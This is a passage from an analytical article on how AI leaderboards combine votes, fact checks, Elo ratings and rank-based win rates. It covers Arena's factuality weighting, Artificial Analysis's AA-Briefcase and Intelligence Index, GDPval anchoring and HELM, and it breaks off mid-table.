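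The cake pan vote is clearly a mistake, but the 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret. Tossing a coin to pick winners would produce disagreement with about half of all votes that weren't ties. If the 500 votes were typical, Surge's reviewers would agree with Arena's voters about as often as chance, which seems unlikely because voters can reliably tell strong models from weak ones. The sample may have included many close battles, and a reviewer can disagree with a vote even when neither reply contains an error. Surge's claim that Arena has no quality control is too strong, since the changelog lists filters, but none of them checks whether the winning reply was true.

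Arena accepts that its voters care about style. In the post that introduced the factuality ranking, it writes that formatting and prose matter in a chat, and that the real worry is a polished reply that hides errors. Style control cannot find those errors, because it lowers the rating of a model that wins with long replies by the same amount whether the replies are true or false.

### Testing many variants in private

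Developers can also use Arena votes to choose which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 unnamed models from Meta on Arena in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy ratings is usually too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

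To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated larger numbers of variants but reported the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

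Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new voters rate the released model. It also noted that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer could test variants if the site had capacity.

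LMArena is probably right about luck. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable, because their intervals were roughly 21 points either way, and with errors of that size two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's estimate.

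Fresh votes do not remove real differences between variants. LMArena considers it good for developers to use Arena to find their best model, where "best" means the one voters like most. A developer with 27 equally accurate variants can raise its rating by releasing the most popular one. Meta went further and submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

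Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still permits every developer to test several variants before release. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes address luck in the earlier score, but not the selection of variants for their popularity with voters.

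### From a reply to a soft win

The factuality ranking measures errors directly. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates its launch to 14 July 2026. It covers text conversations and conversations with web search, and at launch visitors had to switch it on. It was probably still off by default on 26 October 2026, since the leaderboard changelog lists no change to the default up to that date. This is weak evidence, because that changelog doesn't list the launch either.

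Arena first picks battles at random and splits each reply into individual claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old", whether or not that is true, but would drop "The current president is doing a good job".

Several AI agents then search the web for evidence on each claim, and the system estimates the probability that the claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 should be true.

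The score of a reply is the average probability of its claims. If the left reply has an average of a(L) and the right reply a(R), the result of the battle is

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a(L) − a(R)) / T))

The soft win f is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the left reply's lead grows. The temperature T determines how large a lead has to be to count as a clear win. Suppose the left reply makes five claims, four with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.20, while the right reply makes two claims with 0.95 each. The averages are 0.80 and 0.95. With T = 0.15, f is 0.27, so the left reply gets about a quarter of a win. With T = 0.05, f is 0.05.

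Because the score is an average, the reply with four well-supported claims ranks below the one with two, and Arena accepts this. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the fact checks as very pedantic. It says the stakes would have to be extremely high for someone to prefer a reply with very little information, all of it true, to a helpful one that is 90% true.

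By the launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. Replies contained about 5 claims on average in text battles and nearly 10 in search battles. In text battles, 87% of claims were true, compared with 89% in search battles.

### Replies without claims

At least one reply made a checkable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles. A poem or a refusal may contain none, so Arena needs a rule for replies with no claims to average.

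| Checkable claims | Result of the fact check |
|---|---|
| In both replies | Soft win from the gap between the averages |
| In one reply, true on the whole | Tie (0.5) |
| In one reply, false on the whole | Loss for the reply with the claims |
| In neither reply | None; only the human vote counts |

A reply with claims can at best tie with a reply without any. A model that never made a checkable claim would therefore get at least half a win in every fact check that counted, and on factuality alone it would do better than many useful models.

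A model could gain on factuality by making fewer claims. Arena relies on the votes to prevent this, since people rarely prefer a reply that doesn't answer the question. The votes should stop a model from gaining by refusing everything. A model that leaves out only its least certain claims would gain on factuality and might lose few votes, and it would also be the better model for many users.

### The composite loss

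A Bradley–Terry fit to votes alone minimises a loss, a number that grows as the fitted strengths predict the votes less well. Arena's composite model adds a second loss for the fact checks and minimises

L(s) = (1 − w) · L_vote(s) + w · L_fact(s) + λ · Σ s(i)²

with

L_vote(s) = −(1/N) · Σ [v · log p + (1 − v) · log(1 − p)]

L_fact(s) = −(1/M) · Σ [f · log p + (1 − f) · log(1 − p)]

In these formulas, s is the list of the models' strengths and s(i) is the strength of model i. The probability p that the left model wins a battle comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The human result v is 1 if the left model won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie, and f is the soft win. N is the number of battles with votes, and M is the number with a fact-check result. The factuality weight w is 0.25 by default, so the votes have a weight of 0.75. The last term, with a small constant λ, discourages extreme strengths,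 so even a model that won every battle would get a finite rating.

Each model has a single rating, which has to predict both human votes and fact checks. If people prefer A to B but B is more truthful, the fitted ratings are a compromise between the two results.

Suppose A leads B by 40 Elo points when w = 0, where only votes count, and trails by 100 points when w = 1, where only factuality counts. The combined lead is then approximately

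(1 − w) · 40 − w · 100 = 40 − 140w

With w = 0.25, this is 30 − 25 = +5, so A stays narrowly ahead. The order flips at w = 40/140, or about 0.29.

The calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that each loss is an average per battle, as in the formulas above. If the losses were sums, the votes would have much more than 75% of the influence because there are more of them. The other two are that the gaps between models are small and that both losses curve equally sharply around their minimums, so that the compromise falls at the weighted average. The equal-curvature assumption can fail on a full leaderboard, where the audited battles may involve a different mix of opponents.

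With only two models and average losses, the fitted win probability is exactly the weighted average of the two win rates. A 40-point lead means winning 55.7% of the votes, and a 100-point deficit means winning 36.0% of the fact checks. Their weighted average is 50.8%, which corresponds to a lead of 5.5 points, and the order of the models still flips at w = 0.29.

### Can an unfactual model still come first?

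Arena states that with a weight of 25%, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". In the approximation above, a model that leads a rival in votes falls behind only if its factuality deficit is more than three times that lead, since 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model with a 40-point lead in votes can trail by up to 120 points on factuality and remain ahead. At a 120-point deficit, the rival would win two out of three fact checks between them.

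The statement holds if the leading models are close in votes. A model that leads by 5 points in votes loses first place if its factuality deficit is more than 15 points. The statement is less reliable when a developer tunes a model for votes. The two versions of Cohere's larger model differed by 38 points, and a gain of that size in votes would offset a factuality deficit of 114 points.

Under a weighted loss, enough favorable votes can always make up for a model's false claims. To exclude inaccurate models however popular they are, Arena would need a gate, a rule that sets a score to zero when a condition fails.

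### The temperature as a second weight

Arena sets T so that the soft wins have the same variance as the human votes. This makes the fact checks quite decisive. For example, if a fifth of votes are ties and the rest are evenly split, the variance of the votes is 0.20. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap between two replies' averages always has the same size and only its direction changes. For the soft wins to have the same variance, the more truthful reply must get about 0.95 and the other about 0.05, which requires T to be about a third of the gap.

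Setting T equal to the gap would make the rule less steep, with soft wins of 0.27 and 0.73. In the example with A and B, A's share of the fact checks would rise from 36% to 43%, because it would get more credit for each loss. Its factuality deficit would shrink from 100 points to about 51. With w still at 0.25, A's combined lead would grow from 5 points to 17, and A would stay ahead until w reached 0.44. At the original temperature, Arena would have to cut w to about 0.15 to get the same balance between votes and fact checks.

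The 25% weight, w, therefore only partly determines how much factuality counts relative to votes. The temperature, T, matters too, and it depends partly on things unrelated to truth, such as how often voters choose a tie. In the chats that Arena turns into battles, every counted vote picks a winner. If Arena recalculated T after adding many such votes, the higher variance would lower T, and factuality would count for more even though w stayed the same.

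Votes and soft wins with equal variance can also carry different amounts of information. In a reply with five claims, one false claim can lower the average by up to 20 percentage points. Some of the variance in the soft wins therefore comes from which few claims a model happened to make, and some of the variance in the votes comes from which visitor happened to vote.

### Which models rise and fall

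Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference and factuality scores, and calls the two largely orthogonal, meaning that one gives little information about the other. Remeli and Hardt found a much stronger match between accuracy and comparisons by judges looking for correctness.

As w grows, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall steeply. Most open models also fall, by varying amounts, with Mistral Medium 3.5 among the exceptions. The pattern is similar when the models can search the web.

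Most of the models at the top of the preference ranking lose points. This can happen even if popular models aren't especially error-prone, because when two measures correlate weakly, the leaders on one tend to be closer to the middle on the other.

Preference scores rose over time for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily on factuality. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 models, although it had released newer ones. A rise in a developer's preference scores was therefore poor evidence that its models had become more factual. These results describe the leaderboard in July 2026, before Arena added Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

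### One weight or the whole curve

Arena argues for combining votes and fact checks because a model can do well on either one without being useful. It can avoid factual errors by saying nothing, or win votes with a long, confident reply that contains mistakes. A single rating that accounts for both penalizes either strategy. Arena kept the factuality weight well below half because its fact checks are stricter than most people would be and it wanted to respect voters' preferences.

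These are good reasons to use some weight between 0 and 100%, but they don't show that it should be 25%. Arena chose 25% because it is enough to keep unfactual models from scoring high, which is a decision about what the ranking should reward. People who use models for different things could reasonably choose other weights. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech might choose 5%, and someone with a legal question might choose 60%. Claims about law and government were the least accurate of the fields Arena examined.

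Visitors to the leaderboard can switch the factuality weight on or off but can't adjust it. The launch post plots each model's score against every value of w, and these curves are more useful than the ratings at 25%. If one model's curve is above another's at every value, no choice of w can reverse their order, though a different temperature might. If the curves cross, the crossing point is the weight a reader would have to put on factuality before preferring the other model.

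The curve is still needed alongside confidence intervals, because Arena calculates the intervals for the composite rating at a given w. They cover the noise in votes and fact checks but not the choice of weight. They also tend to widen as w grows, since Arena has fewer fact checks than votes. Arena also reports a rank spread for each model, which is the best and worst rank the model could have, given the statistical error in all the ratings.

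A's 5-point lead over B at the default weight could easily be noise. A leads by 40 points on votes and trails by 100 on factuality, and these separate results are larger and easier to interpret. Together with the crossing point, they support the claim that, at Arena's temperature, A ranks above B only if factuality counts for less than about 29% of the weight.

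## Artificial Analysis: turning pass rates into Elo and Elo into index points

Artificial Analysis converts finished scores twice, whereas Arena fits votes and fact checks together, battle by battle. In AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, Artificial Analysis turns the share of correctness checks a model passes into Elo points and merges them with ratings from pairwise comparisons. It then turns the merged rating into points on its Intelligence Index, where most of the other components are percentages.

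### How AA-Briefcase grades a task

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated business projects with 91 tasks in total, such as building a financial model or preparing a board presentation. For each task, a model has to find the relevant facts among hundreds of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets, some of which contradict each other. The tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them.

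Each submission goes through three checks. The first is a rubric, a list of criteria that the submission passes or fails, such as whether the model used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusion. For analytical quality, a judge compares two models' submissions and picks the more thorough and better supported one. For presentation, a judge picks the one that looks more professional.

All the judges are language models. Artificial Analysis uses one panel of three for the rubric and another for the comparisons, and a single member decides each verdict. A given rubric check always goes to the same judge, so every model faces the same standard.

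Of the three, the rubric comes closest to measuring accuracy, but its judges see only the submitted files, not the source documents. They are instructed to accept a citation if it is present, specific and well-formed, even if they cannot confirm what the source contains. A convincing invented citation could therefore pass, unless the criterion states the correct fact.

### Synthetic matches

To put the rubric results on the Elo scale, Artificial Analysis creates what it calls synthetic head-to-head matches. A fixed rule, rather than a judge, compares the two submissions' rubric results, and Artificial Analysis then uses the outcomes like votes in a statistical fit. It has not published whether a match covers a single check or a whole task, and this choice can reverse the order of two models.

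Suppose each of the 91 tasks has 20 checks. Model A passes one more check than model B on 60 tasks and ten fewer on the other 31. Over all 1,820 checks, A passes 250 fewer than B, so its pass rate is 13.7 percentage points lower.

If each task is a match, A wins 60 to 31, which gives it a lead of 115 Elo points. Its 60 narrow wins count as much as 60 large ones would. If A had passed one more check than B on every task, it would have won all 91 matches, and no finite Elo lead would have been high enough to fit that result.

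If each check is a match, the two models tie whenever both pass or both fail. Counting ties as half wins, A's share of the matches is 50% plus half the difference in pass rates (A minus B), or 43.1%. B now leads by 48 Elo points. Under this rule, the lead depends only on the difference in pass rates, so a difference of 10 percentage points always gives a 55% share and a lead of 35 Elo points.

### Allowing for unreliable judges

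In September 2026 Artificial Analysis began fitting the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed it for people hired online, some of whom click at random. Each annotator has a quality η, the probability that they pick the output that is truly better. If p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then

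P(annotator picks A) = η · p + (1 − η) · (1 − p)

With η = 1, this is the plain Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5, the annotator picks A half the time whatever the strengths are, so the votes have no effect on the ratings. With η = 0, the annotator always picks the wrong output, and the fit reverses the votes.

Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgments, separately for analytical quality and presentation. The rubric matches have no judge who could pick the wrong winner, so Artificial Analysis uses the plain model for them, without η.

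An η below 1 widens the gaps between models. Suppose A wins 76% of its comparisons with B. The plain model gives A a lead of 200 points. If η is 0.9, Crowd-BT treats some of A's losses as judge errors. Solving 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.76 gives p = 0.825 and a lead of 269 points. The same 76% win rate therefore produces a larger lead in presentation than in the rubric. Artificial Analysis reports that the change largely preserved the order of the models, but it can still alter the relative weight of correctness and preference. It also slightly overstates the reliability of the rubric's judges, who can mark checks wrongly too.

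Artificial Analysis hasn't published the weights of the three parts either. It says only that it combines them with a "maximum-likelihood Elo aggregation". Suppose model X leads model Y by 60 points on the rubric, trails by 100 on presentation, and ties on analysis. With equal weights, Y leads by 13 points overall. If the rubric counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, X leads by 5. Readers therefore can't tell from the combined rating how many failed rubric checks better presentation can offset.

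According to the launch article, grading both ways exposes work that looks polished but is wrong. The three separate results can expose such work by showing a high presentation rating beside a low pass rate, but the combined rating can hide it again. A model can also improve its presentation by checking the layout, which doesn't correct a wrong forecast. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two best models on presentation at launch, looked at images of their work 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did.

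### First place with 3% of tasks complete

Claude Fable 5 had the highest AA-Briefcase Elo at the launch in June 2026, about 720 points above Gemini 3.5 Flash. Under the Elo formula, that lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 98%. Yet Fable 5 met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Both results can be true because the Elo rating compares models with each other, while the 3% is the share of tasks on which Fable 5 met every criterion. Its Elo lead would have been just as large if it had completed no tasks and its rivals had done correspondingly worse. A manager deciding whether to hand over such a task without checking the result therefore needs the pass rate. That standard is harsh, since one missed criterion fails the whole task, and a draft that meets 80% of the criteria may still save hours of work.

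The top ratings have since risen. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard in early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 1781, each with a confidence interval of about ±10 points. These ratings do not show how far the 3% has risen.

### From Elo to index points

Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15% and enters as

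clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where clamp limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 15 × 100/2000 = 0.75 index points. The table shows how much a model would have to improve elsewhere to gain the same amount.

| Component | Weight | Gain worth 100 Elo on AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 15% | 5 percentage points |
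| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 5 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% | 7.5 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 10% | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks on a command line) | 10% | 7.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (factual questions) | 10% | 7.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 15 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | 5% | 15 |
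| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 15 |

If a model goes from being even with a rival on AA-Briefcase to beating it 64% of the time, its index score rises by as much as if it had correctly answered 75 more of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, or completed three or four more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science.

At the launch of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. One index point equals about 133 Elo points. The published totals are rounded, so the real gap could be between just above zero and just under two points.

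AA-Briefcase may well have decided which model came first. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by at least 143 points on the December leaderboard, because GPT-6 Astra is not among the top 15 entries, the lowest of which is rated 1653. The table converts that lead and the launch results on four other benchmarks into index points.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5's lead in index points |
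|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1796 | at most 1653 | at least +1.07 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% | +0.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% | −0.6 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 72% | −1.1 |

Without AA-Briefcase, Opus 5.5 would be 0.7 points behind on these benchmarks. Its deficit on CritPt may be overstated, because Astra's 72% came from a lower effort setting than the one ranked second. Opus 5.5 also had the best result of any model on AA-Omniscience. Even so, the lead Opus 5.5 gets from AA-Briefcase is about as large as the gap between the two totals.

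Halving the range from 2000 to 1000 Elo points would double the value of each Elo point in the index. A gain of 100 Elo points would add 1.5 index points, and Opus 5.5's advantage on AA-Briefcase would add at least 2.1. Doubling the range to 4000 instead would cut that advantage to about 0.5 index points, which might put Astra first.

A narrower range would also need a different starting point. If it ran from 500 to 1500, all of the top 15 entries would exceed the upper limit and get full marks. If it ran from 1000 to 2000, the top models would still get different scores, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which has a rating of 1000, would get zero along with every weaker model. The actual range leaves room at both ends, and Sonnet 5.5's rating at the launch, 1812, earned 66% of the available points. Leaving this room is a sensible reason for a wide range, but it would justify a width of 1800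 or 2400 just as well.

In the earlier example, model B passes 13.7 percentage points more checks than model A. Suppose the two are level on analysis and presentation, and the rubric makes up a third of the combined rating. If each check is a match, B's 48-point Elo lead becomes 16 points in the combined rating and adds 0.12 index points. If each task is a match, A leads instead, by 0.29 index points. If Artificial Analysis had put the pass rate directly into the Index, without converting it to Elo, at a weight of 5% (a third of AA-Briefcase's share), B would have led by 0.69 index points.

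### Why Artificial Analysis anchors and freezes ratings

AA-Briefcase anchors its ratings by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. Without an anchor, subtracting 500 would have no fixed meaning. Raising the anchor to 1100 would add 0.75 index points to every model between the limits of the scale, without changing their order.

Even with an anchor, the other ratings can still move when new models and comparisons enter the fit. MiniMax-M3 had a rating of 1116 in the AA-Briefcase launch article, and six days later Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 1113. A three-point shift is worth only 0.02 on the Index, but it could change a published score even though the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in the Index when it adds a model.

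Freezing also preserves the errors of that day's fit, and models added months apart get ratings from different pools of opponents. The effect looks small so far, as Sonnet 5.5's live rating fell by one point between late October and early December.

The frozen ratings last only until Artificial Analysis changes the method. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in its September 2026 announcement of version 4.2 that it had re-anchored the Elo scale to make ratings more stable as new models arrive. The switch to Crowd-BT followed the same month. The company also reserves the right to change the range's limits of 500 and 2000 as models improve, so that the Index still separates them. Each change to the range would change how many correct answers a win on AA-Briefcase is worth.

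### GDPval and its missing professionals

Anchoring a scale to human work makes its numbers easier to interpret. OpenAI did this in GDPval, its 2025 benchmark. Professionals from 44 occupations, in sectors that contribute heavily to the US economy, based the tasks on their own work. Another expert compares the model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

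Parity with professionals on this measure is 50% plus half the share of ties, because ties count fully toward the model's score. If a model and the professionals were equally good and 20% of comparisons ended in a tie, the model would win 40% and score 60%. With the same share of ties, a model would score 50% if experts preferred its work in 30% of comparisons and the professional's in 50%.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and described it as performing at or above the level of human experts. At that score, the model won more often than it lost unless at least 42% of the comparisons were ties. ai-updates.pages.dev's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a digest of benchmark results from June, attributes to OpenAI a figure of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. At that score, wins and losses would be equal only if about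 70% of the comparisons were ties.

These results are good evidence that experts liked the models' work at least as much as the professionals'. They don't establish that a model can do the professionals' jobs, because GDPval uses well-specified tasks and much of a real job is finding out what needs doing.

GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public but compares models with each other. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 Elo points. That rating was evidence that GPT-5.2 usually beat other models, but it didn't compare GPT-5.2 with people.

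Version 2, in June 2026, restored a human reference point by scoring the experts' work at 1000. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains that a model above 1000 was, on balance, judged to beat human experts. However, the judges were now three language models, while OpenAI's original comparison used people from the relevant occupation.

This lasted about three months. In September Artificial Analysis changed the anchor to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a rating of 1600.

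With the current anchor, a rating of 1800 means that a model should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 76% of the time. Someone who remembers the old scale might misread that rating as 800 points above a professional, which would mean winning 99% of comparisons with one.

The distinction matters because AI companies use these ratings to promote their models. In a talk recorded in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), one of Artificial Analysis's founders said that Anthropic had cited GDPval-AA when it released Claude Opus 4.8.

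In version 4.3 of the Index, GDPval-AA had a weight of 10% and AA-Briefcase 15%, so Elo ratings made up 25% of the total. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, leaving only AA-Briefcase's 15%. One likely reason is that anyone can download the GDPval tasks, and Artificial Analysis wanted more of the Index to come from private tests.

### Gates instead of averages

Some of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks use a gate, which Arena's ranking lacks. AutomationBench-AA, for example, tests models on workflows in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives for the model to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions it must not break. A program checks both by inspecting the final state of the software. If the model breaks any guardrail, it gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

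A model that sends nine out of ten invoices correctly but also emails a salary list to a customer would score 90% on objectives alone. If the task has a guardrail against sharing that list, the gate reduces the model's score to zero.

A gate can change which model leads. Suppose X achieves 95% of objectives but breaks a guardrail on 20% of tasks, while Y achieves 80% and breaks one on 2%. An average weighted 75% on objectives and 25% on respect for guardrails favours X by 91 to 85. With the gate, assuming violations are equally common on easy and hard tasks, X scores 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% and Y scores 0.80 × 0.98 = 78%.

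Artificial Analysis also uses a gate in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal-work test that is not part of the Index. A submission scores zero on a task if it contains one material hallucination, such as a contradiction of the case documents. Preferences helped justify this rule. In studies by Harvey, the legal AI company behind the tasks, experts named hallucinations as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses. If the score were an average, a sufficiently thorough memo with a material hallucination could still outscore a memo without one, even if hallucinations were weighted heavily.

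With a gate, one false alarm can lose a model the credit for good work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a second judge therefore re-examines every suspected hallucination and can dismiss it. A gated score also mixes two kinds of failure. A score of 50% could mean that the model couldn't do half the work or that it hallucinated in half of it, so Artificial Analysis also publishes the pass rate before the gate and the number of hallucinations per task.

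The gate in AutomationBench-AA has little effect on the Index, because it zeroes only a single task and the benchmark counts for only 5% of the total. If more guardrail violations lowered a model's score from 78% to 68%, the model would lose half an index point. It could regain that with 67 more Elo points on AA-Briefcase, some of which could come from better-looking slides. Artificial Analysis would need a gate on the whole Index to keep careless models out of first place.

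### One number for many uses

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the Index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use. It argues that people need a synthesis, and is confident that the Index is more useful for comparing language models than "any other metric in existence today". This argument has some merit. Few people choosing between dozens of models will read nine leaderboards, and nine tests are harder to game than one, especially since 60% of the weight in version 5 comes from tests with private questions or answers.

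At the launch, Opus 5.5 was first on three of the nine benchmarks, Astra on two, and four other models on one each. The Index total therefore depends heavily on the weights, which are 25% each for knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

Artificial Analysis uses other weights for particular professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, these are based on how often each capability appears in real tasks in the field. The table shows the effect on the exchange rate between AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond, assuming that the company converts Elo as it does for the main Index.

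| Index | Weight of AA-Briefcase | Weight of HLE-Diamond | HLE-Diamond gain worth 100 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 15% | 20% | 3.75 percentage points |
| Economics | 30% | 25% | 6 |
| Intelligence Index | 15% | 10% | 7.5 |
| Legal | 25% | 15% | 8.3 |
| Finance & Accounting | 30% | 15% | 10 |
| Healthcare & Medical | 25% | 10% | 12.5 |

The same Elo gain is worth more than three times as many correct answers in healthcare as in engineering. These rates are better justified than an even split because they depend on what people in each field do. But a task's frequency is only a rough guide to its importance. A lawyer may seldom need to worry about an invented precedent, but a single one can ruin a case.

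Readers can also mistake a change in the Index for a change in the models. Artificial Analysis announced that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, "fall further behind in v5". The gap between the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi trails Opus 5.5 by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 31 on HLE-Diamond, both new to the Index, and these two gaps alone lower its score by almost 7 index points. Version 5 also dropped three older tests. The new tests may have revealed a real weakness, but the wider gap is not evidence that open models were improving more slowly. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

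Small leads can also come from the grading or the choice of tasks. In August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer grading models for several tests, most totals moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science add sampling error. For a score near 60%, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or 0.9 index points. The error is smaller when two models attempt the same tasks three times each, as they do here, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better overall.

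Readers often treat the total as a final judgment of a model's capability. In August 2026, Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" after it scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. The result is impressive for such a small model, but models with nearly equal totals can have very different strengths.

Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* shows the total on each card in a gallery of language models, along with a profile of the model's results in knowledge work, coding, science and the general category. For Opus 5.5 and Astra, the science part of this profile would show Astra ahead on both benchmarks, which readers couldn't tell from the totals of 58 and 57.

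## HELM and ONEBench: combining ranks instead of scores

Artificial Analysis had to decide how many correct answers a win on AA-Briefcase is worth. A tester can try to avoid that decision by recording only which model did better on each metric, not by how much. Seconds, percentages and votes all become rankings, which the tester combines like ballots in an election. Stanford's HELM and the academic project ONEBench have both used this approach. It removes the units, but combining the rankings still sets an exchange rate between metrics, which is harder to see than when scores are combined directly.

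### Mean win rate

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a set of public leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. In an example from the 2022 paper of the same name, one test run produces an accuracy of 0.571, a calibration error of 0.221 (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better) and a runtime of 0.147. Averaging these three numbers would not give a meaningful score.

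Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, had a milder version of this problem. Some of their tests counted exact matches with the correct answer, while others measured how many words an answer shared with a reference text. They considered an average of such scores dubious and ranked the models by mean win rate instead. For K models and J tests, the mean win rate of model i is

(1/J) · Σ (number of models that i outscores on test j) / (K − 1)

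A "win" here is a higher score, which a program calculates from reference answers. Nobody chooses between two answers, so a mean win rate of 90% is no evidence that people prefer the model. An answer that people would prefer can even score lower. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 on HELM Lite because it was worse at following instructions, and models could lose marks for surrounding a correct answer with extra chat. Liang and colleagues accept that the format wouldn't matter to a human reader.

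Later HELM leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report mean scores. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards have been closed to new evaluations since 1 June 2026.

### An exchange rate set by the other models

HELM Long Context, one of the later leaderboards, tests how well models handle very long documents. Stanford CRFM published the scores of 11 models on its five tasks, which is enough to calculate mean win rates and compare the two methods. The table shows the models in second to fifth place by mean score, with ties counted as half a win.

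| Model | Questions on one passage | Questions across passages | Quiz on a novel | Summary of a novel | Finding repeated requests | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 | 67% |
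| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 | 72% |

GPT-4.1 mini falls from second place to fifth, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. On questions across passages, GPT-4.1 mini leads Maverick by 9 points and gets 3.5 more wins. On the quiz, it trails by only 7 points but gets 5.5 fewer wins, because more of the other models scored between the two. A point on the quiz therefore adds about twice as many wins as a point on questions across passages, although nobody chose that weighting. Maverick also gains a win from its lead of 0.001 on summaries, which is almost certainly noise in a test with 100 items.

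Ranking models by wins can even reverse their order by accuracy if the tester counts wins question by question and gives no credit for ties. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives an example with three models and two equally common types of question.

| Model | Accuracy on type 1 | Accuracy on type 2 | Mean accuracy | Share of comparisons won |
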